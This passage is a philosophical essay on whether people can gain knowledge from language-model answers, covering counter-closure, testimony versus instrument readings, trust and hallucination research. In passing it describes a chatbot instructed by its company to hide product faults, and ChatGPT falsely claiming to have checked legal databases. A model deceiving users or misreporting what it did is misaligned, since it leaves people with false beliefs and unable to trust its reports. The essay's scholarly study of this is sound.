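Closure lets us infer knowledge of a conclusion from knowledge of its premises, whereas counter-closure lets us infer the speaker's knowledge from the hearer's. The word "solely" restricts counter-closure considerably. For example, the principle does not apply to a user who reads "1689" in a chatbot's answer and then finds the same year in an encyclopedia.

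Michael Dummett held a weaker principle, which requires knowledge only at the start of the chain. In Carter and Nickel's version, from *On Testimony and Transmission*, a hearer at the end of a chain of speakers knows p only if the first speaker knew p other than by testimony. The speakers in between need not know p. Philosophers do not always distinguish the two principles. Baggio cites a 1993 paper by Tyler Burge in support of the strict one, while Carter and Nickel read it as a defence of the weaker one.

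The strict principle yields a short argument:

1. Nobody comes to know something solely from a source's word unless the source knows it.
2. A language model knows nothing.
3. So nobody comes to know anything solely from a language model's word.

Philosophers usually support the second premise by arguing that knowledge requires belief and that models have no beliefs. Some dispute this, but the thought experiments below are objections to the first premise. The argument is valid, and it implies that even a model that had never made a mistake, and could not easily make one, would transmit no knowledge to its users.

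Under the weaker principle, the treaty user may know the date if the model counts as a link in the chain, because historians knew when Russia and China signed the Treaty of Nerchinsk and their books went into the training text. But the principle would still rule out learning anything that a model was the first to work out. It also states only a necessary condition, so the historians' knowledge doesn't guarantee that she knows the date when a weak model produces "1689" by a lucky draw.

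### Teachers, a liar and a diagnostic system

The most famous counterexample is Jennifer Lackey's creationist teacher, Stella, who appeared earlier in Zhao's adaptation. In the original, Stella admits that the scientific evidence is against her, and she thinks a teacher's duty is to present what the evidence supports. She prepares her notes from reliable library books and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it. Yet her pupils believe it because she said so, and they seem to know it as well as any other class would, in which case the strict principle is false.

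Carter and Nickel contrast Stella with Ian, an eight-year-old whose father, Rupert, has laryngitis and gets him to phone the internet company and repeat its instructions. Ian understands none of them, but Rupert uses them to fix the connection. Defenders of the principle can dismiss this case more easily than Stella's by saying that Ian passes on hearsay and works more like an answering machine than a witness. That reply doesn't apply to Stella, because she explains and endorses what she teaches.

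Unlike Stella, who lacks a belief, Lackey's consistent liar, Bertha, has a false one. A head injury has left Bertha prone to lying about the wild animals she sees. A surgeon cannot repair the damage, so he secretly adds a second lesion that makes her misperceive animals in a pattern that exactly offsets her lies. When she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and, meaning to deceive, says it was a deer. She tells Henry that there is a deer nearby, and he believes her. Bertha doesn't know that there is a deer nearby, but her statements about wild animals are as reliable as an honest observer's. This reliability distinguishes her from Novak, the MI6 informant whose lie happened to cancel out his mistake on a single topic.

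Lackey concludes that hearers learn from a speaker because the speaker's statements are reliable, whatever the speaker believes. Peter Graham goes further and requires only that the hearer's understanding of the message be reliably connected to the facts. As Carter and Nickel explain his view, we could learn even from wind in the trees that sounded like speech, as long as it would sound like a given statement only if that statement were true. On either view, the first premise of the argument against models is false, and whether we can learn from a model depends on how dependably its words match the facts.

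In other cases, the speaker fails a different condition for knowledge. In one of Lackey's, a surgeon falsely tells Millicent that her eyesight is malfunctioning. She irrationally goes on trusting it, sees a badger in a field and tells her friend Bradley. Because she has a defeater that Bradley lacks, he seems to know about the badger although she does not. In a case of Graham's, Susan sees Judy knock over a statue in a library, but she cannot tell Judy from her twin, Trudy, who is working nearby. Bill, who can tell the twins apart, is looking at Trudy when he hears the crash. When Susan tells him on the phone that Judy did it, he can know this even though Susan can't.

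A chatbot's reader can sometimes make up for what the source lacks, as Bill does. Suppose a model confuses two historians with the same name but happens to credit an article to the right one. A reader who knows that the other historian was a child when the article appeared can rule out the likely mistake. But she and Bill probably don't rely solely on the source's word.

*Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (Malfatti 2019) describes Lilith, a science teacher whose principal asks her to give a seminar on climate change. Lilith reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and explains accurately how greenhouse gases warm the planet. Outside the classroom, she denies that human activity contributes to the warming. Like Stella, she does not hold the belief she gives her students. Malfatti argues that Lilith also does not understand climate change, but that her students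 come to understand it through her teaching.

Baggio adds a case involving a machine to the series. Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years, which no specialist can explain. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and medical history into HealthBot-X, an imaginary diagnostic system. It suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. Tom's doctors review the output, come to believe the diagnosis because of it, and confirm it. HealthBot-X has no beliefs, so it cannot know what is wrong with Tom, but the doctors end up knowing.

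This case is a weaker counterexample than the two about teachers because, once the test result comes back, the doctors' belief rests on the test as well as on the system's output, and counter-closure no longer applies. Baggio replies that the doctors gained a first level of understanding from the output alone and a second from the test. But doctors who order a test to find out whether a diagnosis is right don't yet seem to know that it is. In a better counterexample, HealthBot-X would have a long record of correct diagnoses, and a doctor would accept one of them without a test.

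### Did someone else know?

Paul Faulkner grants that Stella's pupils know about human evolution and that she does not, but he argues that she passes on what other people know. He therefore prefers the principle that a hearer gains testimonial knowledge only if some earlier speaker had it. Stella is the source of her pupils' belief, but the source of their knowledge is the biologists whose work her library books report. On this account, one could also say that a language model that gives the date of a treaty only passes on what other people know.

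Graham responds with a case in which nobody previously knew what the teacher says. Mr Jones, another creationist, has mastered evolutionary theory to teach it. On a school trip he finds a fossil and correctly tells the children that an extinct creature lived on that spot millions of years ago. Jones doesn't believe this, so if anyone is the first to know it, the children are.

Carter and Nickel think critics could object that Jones is no scientist, so they construct a more complex case. Three excellent physicists reject the existence of a certain particle because it conflicts with their religion. One of them observes it anyway and submits a paper to *Nature*, and the other two, acting as referees, repeat the experiment and get the same result. Stella then chooses to teach the finding in an optional physics course. Neither the physicists nor Stella believes the particle exists, but the evidence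 is excellent and the students seem to know that it does. If so, the weaker principle fails as well.

Burge replied to cases of this kind in 2013 by suggesting that the chain as a whole can have the knowledge, with different people holding different parts of it, as with long mathematical proofs that no individual fully grasps. Carter and Nickel worry that this reply is dogmatic without an independent reason to insist that the knowledge must already be somewhere in the chain.

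The suggestion would also give little support to an argument against models. Suppose one research group has shown that a drug blocks a certain enzyme, another has shown that blocking the enzyme lowers blood pressure, and the conclusion that the drug lowers blood pressure first appears in a model's output. On Burge's view, the two groups together may already have had what was needed for knowledge, so a reader could gain that knowledge from the model. Most true answers draw on things that somebody knew, so a principle this permissive would exclude few of them.

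Baggio gives several answers to the conduit objection, two of them from Lackey. The first is that a creationist might have written the textbook too. But the objection would still apply if a biologist had informed the textbook's author, as may have happened, and only a case like that of the physicists removes everyone who knew. The second is that we would have credited Stella with helping her pupils to know the theory if she had believed it, so we should not deny her the credit just because she doesn't believe it. A defender can reply that we would credit a believing Stella because she would have had knowledge to pass on.

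Baggio adds that Tom's doctors would probably never have thought of the antibody test without HealthBot-X. That makes the system important, but a patient's chance remark can also prompt a doctor to order the right test, without the doctor taking the patient's word for the diagnosis. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a stronger example. Baggio argues that scientists knew the relevant physics but could not in practice work out many of the structures, so the program started new chains of knowledge. But AlphaFold doesn't converse, so it supports the claim that a machine can be a first source more clearly than it supports any claim about testimony.

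Graham and Bachman's survey also covers replies from defenders of the principle. Some say that a hearer in these cases treats the speaker's words as a sign, like someone predicting the weather from an animal's behaviour. Graham answers that replacing a sincere teacher with Mr Jones would change nothing in the pupils' minds, so they must be relying on both teachers in the same way. Other defenders say that "testimonial knowledge" just means knowledge that a speaker has transmitted. This definition preserves the principle, but chatbot users could then still get knowledge from a model, although it wouldn't count as testimonial.

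Elizabeth Fricker and Faulkner reply more substantially that taking someone's word involves believing that she knows what she is talking about. They add that Stella's pupils are wrong about that, and that nobody can get knowledge from a false belief. This would also count against many chatbot users. However, Ted Warfield describes a case in which a false belief does seem to lead to knowledge. A man's watch shows 2:58, and he concludes that he is not late for his meeting at 7. The time is actually 2:57, but he surely knows that he is not late.

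Baggio explains that the man would still have grounds for his belief if he discovered his mistake. If he learned that his watch was a minute fast, he could still reason that it was about 2:58. But in a case like the earlier one about a Ford in the office, the believer would have no grounds left if he learned that the person he had in mind doesn't own one.

We can apply the same test to a user who thinks that a model knows history. If she learned that it knows nothing, she might fall back on having checked dozens of its dates in encyclopedias and found nearly all of them correct. Her mistake about the model's mind would then be harmless. But if she trusted it only because it seemed to understand the subject, she would have nothing to fall back on either.

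### Does a model do what the teacher does?

Audi also objects to the teacher case itself. He argues that if Stella would teach whatever her school told her to, she could easily have taught something false, so her pupils don't know what she tells them. If they have reason to think the school allows only truths to be taught, they do know, but not solely from her word. Graham objects that this second point would mean that hardly any classroom knowledge is testimonial.

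In *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, Malfatti (2025) answers the first point. As she reads the stories, Stella and Lilith have a stable disposition to say what the best available evidence supports. They would not teach that the Earth is flat, even if the principal wanted them to. This disposition keeps their statements tied to the facts, much as a sincere and well-informed teacher's beliefs would.

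A speaker can also have the knowledge without such a disposition. In an example from Fred Dretske, George always recognises a Médoc and knows that it is a Bordeaux, but he thinks Chianti is a Bordeaux too. After drinking a Médoc at a party, he tells a friend that he had a Bordeaux. He would have said the same after a Chianti, so Dretske denies that the friend learns this from him. Even if language models have knowledge, it therefore does not follow that their users gain any from them.

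Baggio claims that the cases of Stella, Lilith and HealthBot-X have the same structure. In each, a sender conveys information, and a receiver accepts it on some basis, such as the sender's apparent authority, forms beliefs from it, and gains some knowledge or understanding. But a confident crank with trusting pupils also fits this description, except that his pupils gain no knowledge. Stella differs from the crank in why she says what she says, which the description leaves out. Baggio later adds that a genuine source's competence must come from learning processes that reliably track the truth. With that addition, whether a particular model resembles Stella depends on how it works.

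Stella chooses the library's science books over the creationist ones she agrees with. The first stage of a model's training involves no such choice, since it rewards the model for predicting both kinds of book. Other parts of the process come closer to her choice, because developers filter the training text, graders favour answers they judge accurate, and a search tool may rank reputable pages first. Together these could give a model a stable tendency to say what the evidence supports, even if it has no sense of duty. But they only approximate Stella's aim, since graders may also reward confident guesses.

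Malfatti thinks that a source with the right motives is more stable than one without them, but she allows that an imaginary future system, "ChatGPT 95", could be honest in Stella's way and give its users knowledge. It would learn only from the best available information and would recognise the limits of its competence. Recognising those limits seems more important than having the best information, because a model trained entirely on accurate histories could still guess the date of a treaty that those histories rarely mention.

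She also tested ChatGPT 4.0. When she told it that she thought the Earth was flat, it cited the scientific consensus and encouraged her to examine the evidence. When she asked it to help her convince her friends, it listed four arguments that flat-Earthers use and warned that the evidence doesn't support them. The second request resembles an order from an unreasonable principal, and the model partly complied. But two exchanges with an old model can't establish a disposition. The shape of the Earth is also an easy test because so many texts rebut the flat-Earth view.

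Invented cases can refute counter-closure because the principle is a claim of necessity, so one possible exception makes it false. If we accept the verdict on Stella, the short argument against models fails, although its conclusion could still be true for other reasons, such as those about safety. Lackey can stipulate that Stella's notes are reliable, and Baggio can do the same for HealthBot-X, but we need empirical evidence to know whether a real chatbot follows good sources and on which questions.

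### Understanding asks more of the source

Someone can learn from a single sentence that greenhouse gases warm the planet without understanding how they do it. Baggio also states a counter-closure principle for understanding: if a hearer comes to understand something solely through a speaker's testimony, the speaker must understand it. The Lilith case is meant to be the counterexample, and it works only because Malfatti distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding the phenomenon it explains.

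Malfatti says that to understand a theory, a person must know which claims belong to it and how they depend on one another. They must also be able to reason with it, use it to predict and explain events, and say what the world would be like if it were true. A person can do all this without believing the theory, which is why we can understand Ptolemy's astronomy. Lilith meets all these conditions, so she understands the theory that best explains climate change. But she doesn't understand climate change itself, because she rejects that theory. Her students think she is sincere, so they believe the theory as well as understand it, and as a result they come to understand climate change.

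To answer the conduit objection, Malfatti adds that Lilith is the first person to explain a boom in the rat population of southern India. Lilith reasons that rising temperatures and water shortages have killed off the rats' predators. She doesn't believe the theory behind this explanation, so her students are the first to understand the boom.

The parallel with HealthBot-X is weaker here than it was for knowledge. Lilith can answer her students' questions and find the assumption that confuses them because she understands the theory, and Malfatti's conclusion covers only speakers who understand it. According to Baggio, HealthBot-X has no understanding in any rich sense. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, argues that language models cannot understand anything, though they can be powerful tools for people who want to understand something. We can test whether a model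 could do Lilith's job without settling this, because most of Malfatti's conditions are testable abilities, such as drawing inferences and answering questions about why something happened.

Understanding also requires more of the hearer than belief, just as a player who believes everything a coach says about taking penalties still has to kick the ball. Malfatti accepts that an accurate model could easily provide understanding if that only meant knowing the right explanation. She assumes instead that understanding depends on how well a person's beliefs about a subject fit together, so a good teacher has to work out what a student already thinks.

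Malfatti imagines a student who sees wild flamingos at Lake Constance in November and supposes they have escaped from a nearby zoo. The teacher replies that there is no zoo nearby, points out that they are both outside in shirts, and reminds the student of the green parrots they saw at school last week. The student can now see the flamingos, the warm weather and the parrots as effects of a warming climate. When Malfatti mentioned such flamingos to ChatGPT 4.0, it suggested they had strayed while migrating, escaped from captivity or been released on purpose, and advised her to ask the local wildlife authorities. She was impressed that it offered explanations before she asked for any, and thought most users would gain some understanding from them. But it did not mention warmer winters, which were the imagined teacher's explanation, or ask what she already knew about the lake. A user could learn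 from this answer that flamingos sometimes escape from zoos without understanding why these ones were at the lake.

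## Whether a model's output is testimony or an instrument reading

Stella's pupils learn from someone who doesn't know what she teaches, but she is still a person who means to tell them something. A language model may be more like a thermometer. When we read a thermometer, we form what philosophers call an instrument-based belief, rather than one based on testimony. A chatbot's answer seems to fit both descriptions, since it is a sentence produced by a machine. Iizuka (2024) points out in *Taking It Not at Face Value* that asking ChatGPT who the 39th US president was is very similar to asking a friend.

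Wheeler (2020) observes in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots* that the way we treat objects as sources of knowledge often has social and legal consequences. Ganapini (2021) explains in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots (Research Summary)* that, on one common view, you may believe what a person tells you unless you have a reason to doubt it, but you always need a positive reason to believe a watch. You can also blame a person who tells you something false, whereas if a watch is wrong, you can only blame whoever made, sold or misused it.

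### What a reader needs in order to be justified

Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs evidence that a speaker is reliable. Reductionists think so, because they hold that testimony justifies beliefs only through other sources, such as perception, memory and inference. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, state the view as follows. A hearer is justified in believing p on a speaker's word if and only if:

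1. the hearer has positive reasons, which do not themselves come from testimony, to think that the speaker is reliable; and
2. the hearer has no further evidence that what the speaker said is false or improbable.

Anti-reductionists drop the first condition. They treat testimony as a basic source of justification, like eyesight, so a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says unless there is a defeater.

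If we apply reductionism to chatbots, a user who has never checked a model's dates is not justified in believing its claim that the Treaty of Nerchinsk dates from 1689. A user who has checked forty of its dates against an encyclopedia and found them all correct is in a much better position. But the encyclopedia is testimony too, so a strict reductionist would also want her to have reasons from experience for trusting encyclopedias. A developer's published test results raise the same problem.

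Anti-reductionism seems to require much less of her. If she has heard nothing against chatbots, she may believe the answer. But most users have heard that chatbots make things up, which is a defeater. To overcome it, a user needs some reason to think such errors are rare for well-known dates, and that is positive evidence of reliability. The two accounts therefore require nearly the same thing of informed users. They differ most about users who have heard nothing, and it is a little strange that these users should be better placed than informed ones.

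Anti-reductionists can reply that a hearer must also watch for signs of error. According to Iizuka, Adam Carter defended a view of this kind in a 2023 talk, in which he argued that ChatGPT's users can filter what they read. Iizuka shows how much filtering could achieve. Let a be the share of the model's statements that are true, and b the probability that the reader judges a statement correctly, accepting it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The share of her resulting beliefs that are true is then

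P(true | believed) = ab ÷ (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If a model is right 60 per cent of the time and a reader judges its outputs correctly 90 per cent of the time, about 93 per cent of the outputs the reader accepts are true (0.54 ÷ 0.58). A discerning reader can therefore form mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source.

However, a bare year gives the reader very little to judge by. If she judges no better than chance, b is 0.5 and the result falls back to 60 per cent, the same as if she believed everything. Iizuka leaves the real value of b to future experiments, and warns that people who unconsciously treat a chatbot as a person may watch for the wrong signs. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, argues from psychological research that even with human speakers, hearers who monitor for deception form beliefs no more reliably than those who trust blindly.

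The standard for instruments is closer to reductionism. On Ernest Sosa's account, which Iizuka adopts with changes, an instrument must actually be reliable in the situation, and its user must have a non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as having seen it work repeatedly or heard from others that it works. Whether we call a chatbot's answer testimony or a reading therefore makes little difference to the user's justification for a reductionist, but a great deal for an anti-reductionist, who holds that only testimony comes with a default permission to believe.

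### The case against calling it testimony

*AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind the usual view that machines cannot testify: a testifier must have intentions, be open to assessment by norms, and be someone we can trust.

Intentions matter because speakers normally testify on purpose. A chatbot's answer appears to qualify as testimony on Jennifer Lackey's broader definition, under which it can be enough that the hearer reasonably takes the words to convey information. But Lackey separately restricts testimonial beliefs to those we get from persons, who have desires, goals and motives. Freiman accepts that models lack intentions but doubts that testimony always needs an intention to inform a reader. Sylvia Plath's diaries were published after her death, and we can learn from them whether or not she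 wanted anyone to read them. Plath still meant something by what she wrote, though, and it is disputed whether a model could mean anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) criticises arguments that try to debunk the idea that language models have minds.

The assumption about norms comes from writers such as Sanford Goldberg, who holds that a testifier must be someone we can assess as rational and responsible. When a computer gives us false information, he says, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, but not the computer. With a chatbot, it is often hard to tell whom to blame. A wrong date may be due to the people who chose the training text, those who graded the answers, the company that built the product, or the user who worded the question badly. Freiman calls this the problem of "many hands", after Helen Nissenbaum, and leaves open how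 to divide the responsibility.

The argument about trust draws on Annette Baier's distinction between trusting people and merely relying on them. If your car's speedometer fails, Álvarez and Espinosa write, you will not feel let down by it, however much you relied on it, but you may well reproach a doctor who misses a common disease. They explain the difference with Paul Faulkner's definitions. In predictive trust, you depend on someone to do something and expect that they will. In affective trust, you also expect your dependence to give them a reason to do it. The treaty user can have predictive trust in a model. If she asks a friend and mentions that she has an exam tomorrow, she can also expect the friend to take more care for her sake. Mentioning the exam to a chatbot may change its answer too, but if the chatbot has no concern for her, her dependence is not its reason for answering differently.

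Faulkner thinks affective trust supports belief because social norms make honesty likely. People who mislead those who depend on them lose their reputations. Companies that sell chatbots can also lose their reputations, but those depend on the general quality of the product. A company may never learn that its model gave one user the wrong year for the Treaty of Nerchinsk.

Even if all three arguments succeed, they show only that the user does not gain knowledge by testimony. Elizabeth Fricker calls recorded announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but she accepts that a traveller who discovers the voice is automatic still has good grounds for believing it.

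### Machines that could deceive

Wheeler argues from within reliabilism that some robots can testify. If knowledge depends only on reliable processes, witnesses and sundials look much alike, so something else must distinguish them. Wheeler proposes that only testifiers can deceive, and concludes that some robots are testifiers because engineers can design them to deceive. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (Weng Hong, 2026) also defends AI testimony by an argument from deception, and concludes that we don't need a separate category for it.

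Bernard Williams denied in 1973 that machines could be insincere. As Álvarez and Espinosa explain, he thought that a person can believe one thing and say another without anything going wrong, whereas a machine whose output departs from its normal inner state has broken down. This no longer looks right as a general claim, because a company could instruct a chatbot to hide a product's faults, and the chatbot would then be working as intended when it gave false answers.

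But the chatbot may not be the deceiver. If a taxi meter added ten per cent whenever the driver pressed a hidden button, it would mislead passengers selectively, but we would blame the driver. Dung and Thormann (2026) discuss whether language models are deceptive agents or merely play the role of one, and what evidence could distinguish the two. If a model only plays the role, it may not meet Wheeler's condition.

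Wheeler's criterion also fits badly with anti-reductionism. If a chatbot could deceive its users and a simple almanac program could not, only the chatbot would be a testifier and so qualify for default trust, even though the ability to deceive is a reason to be more careful with it. Someone who accepts the criterion should probably hold that default trust depends on something other than being a testifier. Ganapini describes another route in Wheeler's article, on which robots become testifiers because people come to treat them as honest or deceitful. That may correctly predict how people will behave, but treating a model as honest does not make the dates it gives more accurate.

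### A category of its own

Freiman proposes a third category, AI testimony, with three conditions. The output must state a proposition or let the user infer one. An AI must generate it and an algorithm must deliver it, with no other human directly involved. Receiving it must feel to the user much like receiving testimony from a person, though this resemblance is a matter of degree. A defibrillator that gives recorded instructions fails the second condition because a person composed the words. A phone that reads out a text message from your brother also fails it, because the testimony is his. Helen, a virtual assistant that reported the number of covid-19 vaccinations from World Health Organization data, meets all three conditions.

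Freiman then defines when someone "obtains knowledge" in this way, adding only that the proposition must be true. Taken literally, this makes every true answer of the right kind a source of knowledge. The weak model, which answers 1689 only 60 per cent of the time, would give its user knowledge whenever it happened to produce that answer. The definition does not require reliability, safety or sensitivity, so it cannot exclude luck. It works better as an account of which outputs belong to the category, with the conditions for knowledge specified separately.

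Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new categories help much, since we could define AI testimony well and still not know when to believe it. A definition may also misclassify some cases. In Bell's example, a student has several models write essays on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in one of them as her own. Her professor recognises that a model wrote it but learns something from it about Soviet media. Because the student chose the essay, a human was arguably directly involved, so Freiman's definition might exclude it.

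Bell suggests that we reason about a model as if it were a human testifier, without claiming that it is one, much as scientists use one system to study another. The method, adapted from the philosopher Mary Hesse, has three requirements. The human and the machine must share observable features. In the human case, those features must cause or ground what we want to know about. And we must know of no difference that would stop them from doing so in the machine.

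Suppose one chatbot dates the treaty to 1689 and another to 1727. If two historians disagreed, we would consider their track records, what other historians think, and any bias they might have. Bell argues that we should judge chatbots the same way. This seems right for track records, but agreement needs more care, because chatbots that learned from the same pages resemble historians who copied one textbook. The comparison with people helps us notice this problem, but to know how serious it is, we need to know how developers trained the systems.

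Iizuka classifies beliefs by how the reader uses the output. If she takes an output that p at face value and so believes p, she regards the source as a testifier. If she uses it to work out something else, she regards the source as an instrument. For example, Iizuka keeps a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late, and knows that the time is about 1:45 when the clock shows 1:55. We can also use people as instruments in this way. If someone sees all colours reversed and calls the sky yellow, a researcher who understands his condition can learn from him that the sky is blue.

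In Iizuka's real example, ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese with a word for losing a battle or a lawsuit. A philosopher who noticed the pattern could replace the word each time and get a good translation. Similarly, if a model always gave seventeenth-century Russian dates in the Julian calendar, which was then ten days behind ours, a reader who knew this could add ten days to get the modern date, even though the output was wrong at face value.

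Users can correct for an unreliable source's errors only if the source is stable, meaning that its outputs vary with the facts in a consistent way. A chatbot's quirks are convenient to study, because users can repeat a question with small changes without being rude, and millions of people can share what they find. But users can't correct for a model that answers the same question with 1689 on some runs and 1727 on others.

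Iizuka's distinction is more convincing than its labels. A user who believes a chatbot's answer of "1689" because its forty earlier dates were correct takes the output at face value, but may think of the chatbot purely as a device. Iizuka would classify her as regarding it as a testifier, even though she trusts it for the reasons someone trusts an instrument.

### Make-believe and the model's own knowledge

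Ruyant (2025) argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that language models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers have constructed, rather than directly representing the world, and that people mostly use them to generate fictitious examples of such text. Conversing with a chatbot therefore means taking part in a fiction in which our imagination plays a central role. On this view, the sentence "Russia and China signed the treaty in 1689" is like a prop in a game of make-believe in which we pretend that someone has told us the date.

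Treating a chatbot's output as fiction does not settle whether to believe it. A historical novel may give the right year for a real treaty, and a reader who knows that the novelist checks such details can learn the year from it. Someone who treats chatbots as fiction likewise needs to explain which statements we may believe outside the fiction, and reliability is an obvious criterion. Ruyant's view is more helpful on responsibility. He adds that these fictions can become "performative" when people appropriate them. For example, a teacher who copies a date from a chatbot into a handout has made a real assertion, and her pupils can hold her responsible for it.

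Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which consists in a set of abilities, and ask how it relates to the "worldly" knowledge that people have. "Instrumental" here describes what the model has, not how its reader forms a belief. A model that answers questions about treaties well could have instrumental knowledge of them without having beliefs about Russia or China. Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply that this wrongly treats language models as agents when they are only models. The dispute has limited importance for the treaty user, because an ability to complete tasks is useful to her only if it extends to the question she asked, and she can investigate that without deciding whether to call the ability knowledge.

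### How people judge a source

If users need positive evidence, they might look for it with the methods people use to judge claims they find online, which Magnus (2025) examines in *On trusting chatbots*. When a shop's website says that a product is out of stock, he believes it without checking, and he asks whether a chatbot deserves even that much trust. His examples come from 2023, mostly from ChatGPT 3.5.

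One approach is to ask whether the source has authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot cannot have any, because it models only what people write and not the world they write about. He compares it to a chess program trained on players' conversations as well as their games, which might respond to a move with an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. He also describes how a judge fined two American lawyers in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When one of the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, the chatbot replied that it had checked legal databases, which it could not do.

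Magnus considers contrary evidence from researchers who trained a language model only on records of the board game Othello and found that it had an internal representation of the board. He replies that an ordinary chatbot's training text also includes Shakespeare's *Othello* and much else, all of which can affect its next move. This shows that a chatbot might make mistakes, but not how often, and the chatbot could still have a good internal model of some subjects. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe an intense debate over whether such systems succeed through human-like capacities or shallow pattern matching.

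People also judge what someone knows by their writing style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so style is some evidence of knowledge. A language model learns to imitate expert prose directly, so its style doesn't provide the same evidence.

The plausibility of the content is more useful, but only for rejecting claims. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, the answer listed its namesakes as William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The thesis's name alone shows that this is wrong. But a plausible answer may still be a guess, and Magnus argues that a chatbot's confident or hesitant wording doesn't help readers judge, because it varies independently of the claims.

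Another method is to test a source on questions you can already answer and then trust it on the rest. (Magnus calls this "calibration", though for language models the word usually means the match between confidence and accuracy.) The method works with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where yours does. But ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument about risk in science quite well and then give a false account of an obscure related thesis. When asked about the thesis on its own, it had said that it had no information. The earlier, easier questions had led it to invent an answer.

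This is another reason not to trust a model on obscure topics just because it is reliable on famous ones. It doesn't undermine tests limited to one kind of question if the user asks each question in a separate conversation.

Finally, people compare several sources. Magnus thinks asking one chatbot repeatedly, or asking several, is little better than asking once. That is true of errors that the answers share, but repeating a question can expose a guess. If a user asked the weak model for the year of the treaty five times, it would answer 1689 every time in only about 8 per cent of cases (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). Magnus also asks why anyone who also consults traditional sources would need the chatbot.

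### Citations and tools

Many chatbots in 2026 can search the web and link to what they find, which answers some of these objections. Magnus says that the right way to find references is to query a library's records, and a chatbot with the right tool can do that. It can also use a chess engine to choose a move. If the treaty user follows a link to a historian's article and reads the date there, she can judge the historian's authority in the ordinary way, and she has a named author who can answer for a mistake. The chatbot has then helped her find a source, as a librarian would, which is a good reason to consult it along with traditional sources.

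All this depends on her opening the link or having evidence that the links usually support the answers. Otherwise the citation may be just another feature of style. Readers associate footnotes with careful scholarship, and links can give the same impression whether or not the linked pages contain the claim.

Search can also make testing on easy questions less informative. If a chatbot answers questions about famous treaties from its training but looks up obscure ones, its success with the famous ones is little evidence of how well it searches. A user who can see when it has searched could test its answers from training and its answers from search separately.

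### Verdicts on the treaty

Three hypothetical users each ask for the year of the treaty, get 1689 without links, and believe it. None of them has heard anything bad about chatbots. Two use a strong model that assigns 99.9 per cent probability to the right year, and one of them has checked forty similar dates. The third uses the weak model and has checked nothing.

| Position | Strong model, unchecked | Strong model, checked | Weak model, unchecked |
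|---|---|---|---|
| Testimony, with trust by default | Justified, and may know | Justified, and may know | Justified, but does not know |
| Testimony or instrument, with evidence required | Not justified | Justified, and may know | Not justified |
| Testimony only from persons who vouch for what they say | No justification from the model's word | Justified only by her checks | No justification from the model's word |
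| AI testimony, on the literal definition | Knows | Knows | Knows |

The verdicts differ most on the user who has a strong model by chance and has checked nothing. Those who deny that she is justified do so because she hasn't checked, since the model would serve her as well as it serves the user who has. There is more agreement about the weak model. Only the literal definition of AI testimony implies that its user has knowledge, and even those who allow her default trust can say that her belief is true by luck. Bell's proposal has no row because its verdict is whatever we would say about a human informant with the same record. Pritchard would probably deny that any of the three users has knowledge, since he thinks that trusting generative AI alone is never safe.

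The positions also differ about who should be held responsible for a mistake. Suppose the weak model produces 1727 and a publisher prints it in a school atlas. If the output was an instrument reading, the publisher relied on a device without testing it, and the company that sold the device may share the blame if it advertised accurate dates. Freiman's category also assigns responsibility to these parties, as the humans and institutions behind the system. Wheeler's argument might make the model a testifier, but a school would still have to seek a refund from the publisher.

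## Measurements of model answers: errors, stability and confidence

The strong and weak models in the treaty examples and their probabilities are invented. With real models, researchers can count false answers, repeat or reword a question to see whether the answer changes, and compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. These measurements estimate some of the quantities that the theories' conclusions depend on, but they don't establish which theory of knowledge is correct.

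### Where false answers come from

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation has one part for each stage of training. For the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, they connect producing statements with the easier task of sorting them. Imagine a test that is half valid statements from the training text and half random but plausible errors. Any language model can take this test if we let it accept a statement whenever it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

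rate of errors produced ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the gap between how often the model produces the statements it accepts and how often the training text contains them.

The proof separately counts the errors that the model accepts and those it rejects. Let s be the share of errors that it wrongly accepts. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a share s of the model's output. Let r be the share of valid statements that it wrongly rejects. Apart from the gap δ, the model must also produce rejected statements at the rate r. Each of them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid statements contribute at most |V|/|E| to that rate, and the rest are errors. Adding the two counts gives an error rate of at least s + r − |V|/|E| − δ. Half of the test is errors and half is valid statements,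 so s + r is twice the rate of sorting mistakes.

The last two terms are small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, and when the model matches its training text well overall. A model that cannot tell true birthday claims from false ones will therefore get many birthdays wrong, even if its training text contains no mistakes.

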